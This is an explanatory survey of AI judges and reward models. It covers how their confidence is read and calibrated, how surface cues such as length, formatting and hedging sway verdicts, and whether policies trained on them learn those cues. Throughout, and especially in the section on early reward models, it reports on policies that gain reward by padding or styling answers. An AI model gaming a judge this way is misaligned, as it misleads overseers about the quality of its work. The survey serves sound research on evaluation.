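# Surface features that make AI judges confident, and whether trained models learn to exploit them

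## What a judge's confidence is and how it enters training

An AI judge is a model that assesses another model's output. Typically, a developer gives a large language model a question, one or two candidate answers and some criteria, and the model returns a score or a preference. Developers use these judgments to rank models, filter data and train new models. A model trained this way learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly, so it can also learn the judge's errors. Some training methods also give more weight to judgments made with higher confidence. That helps if the confidence is well founded, but a judge's confidence might also rise because an answer is long, neatly formatted or free of hedging. Researchers use the term surface features, or cues, for properties like these, which can change without making the answer more or less correct. A model trained on that judge's output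 could learn to include these cues in its answers.

AI judges are appealing because they can evaluate answers at scale. People can apply subtle criteria but work slowly, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU only count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, which open-ended questions often lack. Judging with a model still costs money, and the fee recurs with every new checkpoint. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the fee for GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $0.044 for JEV, a service that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. They let JEV settle the pairs it was confident about and sent the rest, 31% of 1,610 held-out pairs, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the fee. Savings like these depend on the judge's confident verdicts being more likely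 to be correct.

A reward model, like a judge, evaluates answers. Developers typically build one by replacing a language model's text output with a single number and training it on ranked answers until it gives higher-ranked answers higher numbers. The model trained on feedback from a judge or reward model is called the policy.

A pointwise judge scores a single answer, while a pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Pairwise judges differ in what they return. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used some that gave only a verdict, some that scored each answer, and some that chose from a five-step scale running from "A much better" to "B much better". *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that scores and direct comparisons from the same judge, Llama-3.1-70B, contradicted each other in 23% of cases. The paper attributes much of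 this to the coarse five-point scoring scale, which gives many unequal answers the same score.

### Four readings of confidence

The simplest way to learn a judge's confidence is to ask for it. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) prompted judges to return their pick and a confidence from 0 to 100 (the stated number).

A second measure of confidence is the probability the judge gives to the word or letter expressing its verdict. If the model's raw scores for "A" and "B" are l(A) and l(B), the probability of A is e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B)), and the confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. Several tokens can express the same verdict, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums over all tokens that mean yes and, separately, all that mean no before dividing.

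For a reward model that scores each answer separately, the natural measure of confidence is the score margin, which is the difference between the scores of two answers. A logistic function usually converts this margin into a probability.

The last way to measure a judge's confidence is to check how consistent its verdicts are. Tian and colleagues asked the same question ten times with some randomness and measured the share of runs that gave the majority verdict. Another check is to swap the order of the two answers and see whether the verdict stays the same. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses this swap to split the judge's margin into two parts. Suppose a judge calls the first answer much better (+2) and, after the swap, calls the pair a tie (0). Half the difference between these scores, 1, is preference for the answer itself, and half their sum, also 1, is preference for the first slot.

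These readings can differ for a single judgment. In an invented example, a judge prefers answer A and, when asked how confident it is, writes 85%. The probability of its verdict token is 0.9999, which suggests near certainty. When asked to score each answer separately out of ten, it gives both a 7, so the margin is zero and suggests no preference. It picks A in seven of ten repeats, and in four of ten more with the order swapped, for a total of 11 out of 20, or 55%.

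Near-certain token probabilities like the one in that example are common. A judge that reasons in writing reaches its decision before it writes the verdict, so the verdict token only repeats that decision. In 279 responses from such a judge, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a median verdict probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found the same pattern in judges that answer in a structured format, with at least 99.4% of the probabilities above 0.999. Token probabilities are more informative when the judge writes its verdict first, or when a model such as JEV is built to output them.

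Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro. Hsiao studied pointwise judging and found that on recent GPT models, the judge's stated confidence had become a better signal than token probabilities when the prompt warned about overconfidence and made the judge argue both sides. Older advice favored token probabilities. A result about "judge confidence" therefore holds for one way of measuring it, and often for one generation of models.

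Agreement between different judges can also be misleading, because models with similar training can share a mistake. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give an example from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Every judge on the panel chose A, but the reference label was B. The case's extreme sensitivity to the order of the answers revealed the problem.

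### Calibration and error detection

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

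ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Confidence differs from accuracy by ten points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by each bin's share of the verdicts, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

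For many purposes, it matters more whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The judge in the example scores only 0.62, although its ECE looks decent.

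A judge can have perfect calibration without any ability to discriminate between its right and wrong verdicts, and it can also discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated. A judge that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. One that reports 99% when right and 98% when wrong has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated if it errs often. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) adds resolution as a third property. A judge that only reports 80, 90 or 95 leaves a developer almost no choice of threshold, even if those scores rank the cases well.

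An AUROC below 0.5 means that the judge tends to be more confident in its errors than in its correct verdicts. Qi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the token probabilities of three Qwen judges. Li and colleagues report that JEV's confidence was worse at detecting its errors when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers matched in style.

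The method of measuring a judge's confidence also affects how well calibrated the judge appears. In tests by Tian and colleagues, where most judges were overconfident, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time both when it stated its confidence as a number and when it answered ten times. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 18 points using the stated number and 35 points using the agreement among the ten answers.

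### A simple model of cues

It helps to have a formula for what a cue does to a judgment. The simplest useful one is

P(judge prefers A) = σ(a × quality gap + b × cue gap)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The quality gap is how much better A is than B, and the cue gap is how much more of the cue A has, for instance how much longer it is. The weights a and b measure how strongly the judge responds to quality and to the cue, respectively. In this model, an unbiased judge has b = 0.

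The formula comes from work on human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to the logistic regression behind the site's model rankings. They measured length differences relative to total length, because a 20-token gap matters between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but not between answers of 500 and 520. Length was the dominant style factor, and some models moved a good deal in the ranking once the regression accounted for length. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same regression to AI judges. The weights are hard to estimate precisely, though. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimated the weight on length at 0.17 in one stage of human voting, with an interval that includes zero, and at 0.39 in the other.

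For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. If A is better by one unit and the answers are equally long, the judge prefers A with probability 0.73. This rises to 0.82 if A is one unit longer and falls to 0.62 if B is one unit longer, but the verdict is A in all three cases. If A is better by only 0.3 units, the judge prefers A with probability 0.57 when the lengths are equal and 0.45 when B is one unit longer, which changes the verdict to B.

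In all of these cases, the cue moved the judge's margin, which is the sum inside the brackets, by half a unit. A verdict flips only if that shift carries the margin across zero. So a cue that changes verdicts should normally also shift margins, including on the many pairs where the verdict doesn't flip. Confidence rises when the cue is on the answer the judge already preferred and falls when it is on the other one, so an experiment that places the cue at random and measures only average confidence might find no effect.

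There is good evidence for this pattern. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models of JEV's kind, recording both verdicts and probabilities. Across most of their tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. For four kinds of cue, among them answer order and emotional tone, the typical model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of the prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. That is about as often as the verdict flipped. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a fake citation on the better answer, which overturned confident verdicts as well. In the terms of the model, b times the cue gap was large enough to outweigh a clear difference in quality. (With a judge whose token probability is stuck at 0.9999, the shift may be there and the reading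 unable to show it.)

A cue can decide a judge's verdicts without making its confidence miscalibrated. Suppose a judge compares a hundred pairs of answers so close that it is right half the time. A cue is then added to one answer in each pair, chosen by coin toss, and the judge always picks the answer with the cue, at 52% confidence. The cue decides every verdict, but the judge is still right about half the time, so its confidence remains close to its accuracy. Showing miscalibration requires confidence readings and correct labels, and a count of flipped verdicts includes neither.

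Good calibration also doesn't imply resistance to cues. Of the eight models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, D1 had one of the lowest calibration errors on real user questions, 0.07, but reacted wrongly to about 12 in 100 altered prompts beyond what chance would explain. Solar Decide had the highest calibration error, 0.25, and the lowest rate of wrong reactions, about 8 in 100. However, it was so erratic that some of its biases may have gone undetected.

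A positive b is not always a mistake, because a judge has to infer quality from what is on the page, and some cues are good evidence of it. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out about their own regression. Humans also tend to prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models that recorded their verdicts, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, the two hardly differed when the answers were of similar length, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than humans did. Humans therefore share some of the judges' preference for longer answers, and only the rest looks like a fault, assuming the humans are right.

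If longer answers are better more often, a judge that gives length the right weight will be more accurate than one that ignores it, and calibrated too. But that weight is only right for the answers it was tuned on. Once a policy learns to pad its answers, length stops indicating quality, and the same weight b introduces error.

This is also why the size of b is hard to measure from ordinary data, where cue and quality are correlated. Researchers either try to edit an answer so that only the cue changes, or use an independent estimate of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) takes the second approach to study judges that favour their own answers. It compares each judge's ratings with reference scores and adds a separate length term for each judge.

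### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of judge bias often slide between three statements.

1. **The cue moves verdicts.** To show this, one presents the same pairs with and without the cue and counts changed verdicts. One also has to repeat the unaltered prompt, because judges change some verdicts for no reason at all, and subtract those.
2. **The cue moves confidence when correctness is held fixed.** This takes a confidence reading and correct labels. The comparison has to run separately among right verdicts and among wrong ones. Otherwise a cue that merely causes more errors, which tend to carry lower confidence, would look like a direct effect on confidence.
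3. **A policy trained on the judge learns the cue.** Only a training run can show this. The policy should produce more of the cue afterwards, and more than a comparison policy trained without that incentive, since training changes length and style for other reasons as well.

Most studies of judges address only the claim about verdicts. If the logistic model holds, the claim about confidence follows fairly directly, subject to the limits of the reading. The claim about a trained policy needs much more evidence than either verdicts or confidence can provide. The policy has to be able to produce the cue, which rules out answer order. A judge may strongly favour whichever answer comes first, but a policy does not choose its slot, so with random ordering the bias only adds noise. The cue also has to vary among the policy's own samples, or training has nothing to select. Finally, it has to compete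 with every other way of getting the judge to prefer an answer, including giving better answers.

### How judgments become training signal

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. AI judges can replace the people, the reward model or both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and direct alignment among the main ways to optimise the policy. The common examples are best-of-N, GRPO and DPO, respectively, and each uses the judge's confidence differently.

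The simplest method is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the top one, either to show to a user or to fine-tune the policy on, which is rejection sampling. Only the ranking matters, not the margin between scores. In the cue model, suppose quality and cue vary independently among the samples, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is quality plus half the cue. The best of 16 answers will then on average be 1.58 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.79 above it in the cue. The cue's gain is half as large because its weight is half as large, and a larger N raises both gains.

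DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, does away with the reward model and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as much easier to implement and tune. A judge (or a person) marks one answer in each pair as the winner w and the other as the loser l. The policy π then trains to make w more likely and l less likely, relative to a frozen copy π₀ of itself. For one pair the loss, which Pan et al. (2026), in *Curr-RLCER*, write out as an average over the data, is

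−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

where β sets how closely the policy must stay to the copy. Nothing in this expression records how sure the judge was. A pair decided at 51% pushes as hard as one decided at 99%, unless the developer multiplies the loss by the judge's confidence. A cue therefore enters plain DPO through the verdicts it flips, and also through any pairs in which the answer with the cue won on merit, since the policy cannot tell which property earned the win.

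GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The method subtracts the group's mean from each reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. According to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), comparing rewards within the group removes the need for a separate network to estimate the expected reward, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. The reward can come from a judge's scores or from its comparisons between answers. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a judge runs the group through knockout rounds in which the answers collect points.

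GRPO uses the size of the scores, so a cue can affect training without changing any verdict about which answer is right. Suppose four answers are equally good, and a judge gives three of them 7.0 and the fourth, which has tidier headings, 7.2. The mean is 7.05 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the tidier answer gets a signal of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A bonus of two points instead of 0.2 would produce the same signals, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When the answers in a group are about equally good, even a tiny preference for a cue therefore produces as strong a training signal as a large one.

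## Calibration studies: when a judge's confidence matches its accuracy

Giving confident judgments more weight in training only helps if the judge is right more often when it is confident. To test this, researchers collect a judge's verdicts on answers with known labels, along with a measure of its confidence. Judges are often badly overconfident on hard tasks and much less so on easy ones. Their confidence also varies a lot in how well it separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and on some tasks it doesn't separate them at all.

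### Overconfidence on hard pairs

Tian and colleagues ran 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other has a subtle error. When the judges stated their confidence as a number, Qwen3-235B did best, with 77% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12 points. Mistral-Nemo did worst, with 20% accuracy and an ECE of 74 points.

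Most of this spread in ECE comes from differences in accuracy. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE; otherwise, that sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The sum falls between 84% and 95% for 12 of the 14 judges, so most of them seem to have reported about 90% confidence regardless of their accuracy.

An accuracy of 20% is odd on a two-way choice, where guessing gives 50%. The scoring may have required the right verdict in both answer orders. If so, some of the measured overconfidence comes from comparing the judge's confidence in a single verdict with how often it got both right.

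ECE covers all levels of confidence, but a developer who filters data by confidence cares mostly about the extremes. Tian and colleagues therefore propose the TH-Score, which counts only verdicts with a confidence within ten points of 0 or 100:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts counted

The score is positive if the judge gets more than half of its extremely confident verdicts right. GPT-4.1 was extremely confident on 38% of the pairs and right on 83% of those, which gives a score of 15.1. Mistral-Nemo was extremely confident on 89% of the pairs and right on 20% of those, which gives −23.3. The published scores are half as large as these, and some models' scores are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so the scores are best read as a rough ranking.

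The paper's remedy is an ensemble called LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which one model reads several judges' verdicts, confidence numbers and explanations, then gives its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. A simple majority vote had an accuracy of 80.0% and an ECE of 10.8 points. Adding the fuser's accuracy and ECE suggests an average confidence of about 93%, so its better calibration came from more correct verdicts rather than lower confidence. The choice of fuser also matters a lot. GPT-4o in the same role scored 49.7%, no better than it did alone, and was right in only 6 of the 118 cases where it overruled the majority.

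Newer models can state their confidence much more accurately, at least about their own answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was among Google's newest models.

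The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of that spread reflects what the models know. It is also unclear how much of this carries over to judging. A judge assesses text another model wrote, and the length or polish of that text can affect the judge's confidence, an effect with no counterpart in a multiple-choice quiz.

### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

Radharapu and colleagues estimated a judge's confidence from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, instead of asking the judge how sure it was. They trained a linear probe to predict whether the verdict was right from a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the judgment, usually from a middle layer. Training minimized the Brier score, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The labels came from Preference Proxy Evaluations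 (PPE), which has about 12,700 pairs of correct and incorrect answers and 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

The probe was much better calibrated than the alternatives on new pairs from PPE and on JudgeBench, but not on RewardBench, an easier set that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The ECE for Llama 70B, in points, shows the pattern:

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Probe |
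|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the last row's result to judges' high accuracy on RewardBench, which makes high stated confidence look well calibrated and the more cautious probe look underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), found the same pattern outside judging, with models most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is less confident when it is wrong.

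The probe was also not much better than stated confidence at picking out errors. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence, and stated confidence did better for one judge, GPT-OSS-20B. So the probe mainly corrected the scale of the confidence and did little to improve how it ranked verdicts. The ranking matters more for training because it determines which judgments get the most weight.

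Nobody knows yet which features of an answer such a probe relies on, and the paper leaves this to future work. If a judge is right more often when the better answer is also longer, a probe trained on its verdicts could learn to use length as well.

Qi and colleagues scored the judge's written reasoning for signs of inconsistency, such as steps that contradict the final verdict. On three public test sets, where GPT-4.1-mini checked claims and summaries against a source, these scores had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for the judge's token probabilities. On data from their own company, surface features of the reasoning, such as its length and number of hedges, reached an AUROC of 0.84 by themselves. These features didn't generalize to other data, but the measure of contradiction did.

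### Where confidence locates errors

The best evidence on how this varies by task comes from Li and colleagues, who let JEV decide the pairs it was confident about and sent the rest to GPT-6. They took JEV's confidence to be the probability it assigned to its verdict. The AUROCs below measure how well this confidence separates JEV's correct verdicts from its errors.

| What JEV judged | Accuracy | AUROC |
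|---|---|---|
| RewardBench pairs | 92.5% | 0.875 |
| HaluEval: short answers checked against evidence | 87.3% | 0.827 |
| JudgeBench pairs | 78.6% | 0.745 |
| RM-Bench pairs in the same style | 85.4% | 0.839 |
| RM-Bench pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer | 76.6% | 0.764 |
| HaluEval: longer responses without a reference | 53.5% | 0.498 |

(The AUROCs for RM-Bench use confidence averaged over both answer orders. The others use a single judgment.)

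JEV's confidence works best when the verdict is evident from the text and less well when JEV would have to derive an answer, as in much of JudgeBench. GPT-6, which stated its probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.907 on JudgeBench. But 25% of its errors there had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12% of JEV's and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When swapping the two answers changed the verdict, JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 in only 3 of 95 cases, while Qwen3.5's was in 70%.

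The RM-Bench rows bear most directly on surface features, because RM-Bench writes each prompt's correct and incorrect answers in three styles without changing their content. Even JEV's confident verdicts were less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Among verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.99, JEV was wrong on 52 of 366 such pairs (14%), compared with 20 of 385 (5%) when the styles matched. Above 0.99, it was wrong on only 5 of the 354 pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer (1%).

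Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. On JudgeBench pairs whose answers clearly differed in length, JEV picked the longer answer 46% of the time, and the longer answer was correct 50% of the time. The change of style on RM-Bench also had little effect on GPT-6's accuracy, which fell from 91.8% to 90.1%.

The worst result came from 200 longer responses to general questions, where the judge had to decide without a source document whether each response contained a hallucination. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of the responses, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, when guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96, respectively. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, which means no threshold on its confidence would have helped. On summaries that came with their source document, all three agreed with about 69% of the labels.

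Wrong labels may explain some of this. In the short-answer part of HaluEval, a member of the team checked 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had misjudged according to the labels, and found that the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. The two sets of longer texts also differ in more than whether a source is present. Still, developers have few alternatives to an AI judge for open-ended text without a reference, so high confidence at near-chance accuracy is a serious problem there.

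A second judge may not catch a confident error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had JEV and several language models score answers against rubrics. They checked three other judges' verdicts on 12 errors that JEV had made with a confidence of 0.89 to 0.95 on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. Of those 36 verdicts, 33 repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with about 18 expected if the errors were independent. The judges may have responded to the same feature of the essays, but the labels could also be unreliable, because the human raters were unanimous on only 6 of the 12.

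### Corrections for overconfidence

If a judge is overconfident in a regular way, a developer can correct it with a calibration map. This is a function, fitted on labeled examples, that turns the judge's reported confidence s into a better probability. The two common forms are

temperature scaling: σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a × logit(s) + b)

where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)) is the inverse of the logistic function σ. With T = 2, for instance, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

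Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a calibration map fitted on one task still works on another. Their 13 judges stated the probability that a single answer was correct, in eight domains including math, code and summarization. The study covered 1,176 transfers across judges, pairs of domains and two models that wrote the answers. In the main group of 448 transfers, a Platt map fitted on another domain made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling fitted on another domain did so in 13%. The best option was to fit the temperature on 16 labeled answers from the new domain, which made the score worse in 9% of cases.

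These numbers come from eight small models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with only 40 answers per domain. Their uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.414, which left a lot of room for improvement, since always answering 50% would score 0.25. Borrowed Platt maps posed more risk to judges whose confidence was better to begin with. Among four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a borrowed map did harm in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a borrowed map worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 answers from the new domain improved it by the same amount.

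The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two tasks was a poor predictor of such failures. Its correlation with the harm done by Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when the second model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that this accuracy gap cannot determine whether a failure will occur. They construct two target tasks with the same gap and the same distribution of scores, where the same map is perfectly calibrated on the first task and off by 50 points on the second.

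Small samples can mislead even within one task. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three benchmarks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. The first sharpens the probabilities, and the other two soften them. On new items, the fitted temperatures helped on HaluEval but hurt on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

Even a well-fitted map of this kind can't remove the effect of a cue. Its only input is the judge's score, so a 0.9 for a padded answer and a 0.9 for a plain one get the same correction. Both forms also preserve the order of the scores (as long as a is positive), which leaves the AUROC unchanged. And a policy's answers keep changing during training, so a map fitted beforehand could become wrong.

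### Length and the margins of early reward models

The most direct evidence that confidence follows length concerns reward models, not prompted judges. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama-7B on three sets of answer pairs: human preferences between long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). These reward models were weak by current standards, with accuracies of 61.5%, 70% and 80%. The results show that a reward model's confidence can follow length almost entirely, but not how often this happens today.

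After each training pass through the data except the first, the researchers recorded each pair's margin, which is the reward model's score for the answer the label preferred minus its score for the other answer. They averaged each pair's margins over these passes. A large positive margin means the model confidently agreed with the label, and a large negative margin means it confidently disagreed. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average margin and computed how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one.

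Most pairs had margins near zero, which means that the reward model had learned little about them. Across the bins, the share of pairs in which the label favored the longer answer rose steadily with the margin, from a minority where the model confidently disagreed with the label to a majority where it confidently agreed. When the model was confident, it therefore usually picked the longer answer, whether or not the label did.

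The preferred answer was the longer one in only 56% of all pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Length therefore predicted the model's confident verdicts much better than it predicted the labels. The logistic model of cues predicts this for a judge that has learned little about quality, because when the weight on quality is small, only a large difference in length can produce a large margin.

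These were training pairs, so the margins don't directly show how the model scored new answers. But when Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. They also balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

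The researchers then trained policies on these reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers from before and after training whose lengths fell within the same 20-token range. Gains at similar length made up 2% of the total on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD. On Stack they made up 53%, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit.

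In a further test, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. A panel of language-model judges compared the resulting policies with the starting model, and only their verdicts counted:

| Preferred over the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
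| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model. The last row suggests that a preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the panel preferred the length-trained policy's answers more often than the longest of eight samples, even though the policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and the longest samples averaged 141. Training on length must have changed something else about the answers too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it wrote more descriptive ones instead.

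Reward models have improved since then, but a large margin can still mislead. Li and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model that was right on 94.0% of RewardBench pairs but only 70.6% of the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. They also used its margin to decide which pairs to pass on to GPT-6. At the threshold they had chosen on a small sample, the combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on RewardBench but 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench.

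### Cues that travel with quality

Longer answers are often better, so a correlation between length and confidence could come from a judge that responds only to content. The confident errors that Singhal and colleagues found, where the label favored the shorter answer, are evidence against this, but they are not conclusive because the labels may be wrong. If some labelers overlooked a good long answer, the reward model may have been right to disagree with them.

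This problem is hard to avoid even in a test set built from scratch. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes 210 short answers to science questions, designed to keep surface cues weak. Each answer contained a random selection of ten required elements. A wrong statement of similar length and topic usually took the place of each missing element, but some were left out entirely. The number of sentences still correlated with the true score at 0.63. Scores from the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with the true scores at 0.92. If the judge's errors were unrelated to length, its scores would still correlate with the number of sentences at about 0.92 × 0.63 = 0.58. A researcher who saw only this last correlation might conclude that the judge was biased toward length.

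Adjusting statistically for quality helps only as far as the measure of quality is accurate. If the measure is noisy, some of the effect of real quality remains and looks like an effect of length. A cleaner test is to change an answer's length or style while keeping its content the same.

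## Controlled edits: length, formatting and hedging

A controlled edit changes a surface feature of an answer but not its correctness. Researchers might pad a 60-word answer to 180 words with filler, or change "The answer is 12" to "I think the answer is 12". They then compare the judge's verdict, score or margin before and after the edit.

How much an edit can reveal about a judge's bias depends on what, if anything, the judge compares the edited answer with. If the judge compares it with the original, neither version is more correct, so an unbiased judge should call a tie or pick each version about half the time. The quality gap in the cue model is then zero, and even a tiny weight on the cue can decide every verdict. If the judge compares the edited answer with a wrong one, the cue has to outweigh a real difference in quality to change the verdict. If a pointwise judge sees only the edited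 answer, the cue has to push the answer's score across the acceptance threshold. The same weak preference could therefore decide nearly every comparison with the original, flip a few verdicts between right and wrong answers, and leave pointwise verdicts unchanged.

The method depends on edits that change only the feature being tested. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may change more than intended. Filler can end up explaining something, headings can make a derivation easier to follow, and a long rewrite can introduce a mistake. One safeguard is to have people judge the same pairs.

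### Markdown against plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers, one pair per question. The two answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in markdown and the other in plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. The style bias in the table is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it runs from −1 to +1. For 30 of the pairs, two people also chose the version they would rather read and use.

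| Judge | Style bias, 50 pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | | 57% |

If the models preferred markdown simply because it is easier to read, people should prefer it too, and they barely did. But the human sample is tiny, with only two readers, one of them Soumik. One reader chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the uncertainty on their overall rate of 57% at about 13 points either way, which leaves a clear gap between the readers and both Claude and the Gemini models, and a narrow one between the readers and Llama.

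The preference also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on math questions, but on creative writing their scores were +0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45). Some of the preference may therefore be reasonable, since headings and lists help more in a derivation than in a story. Thirty pairs are too few to check whether people vary in the same way.

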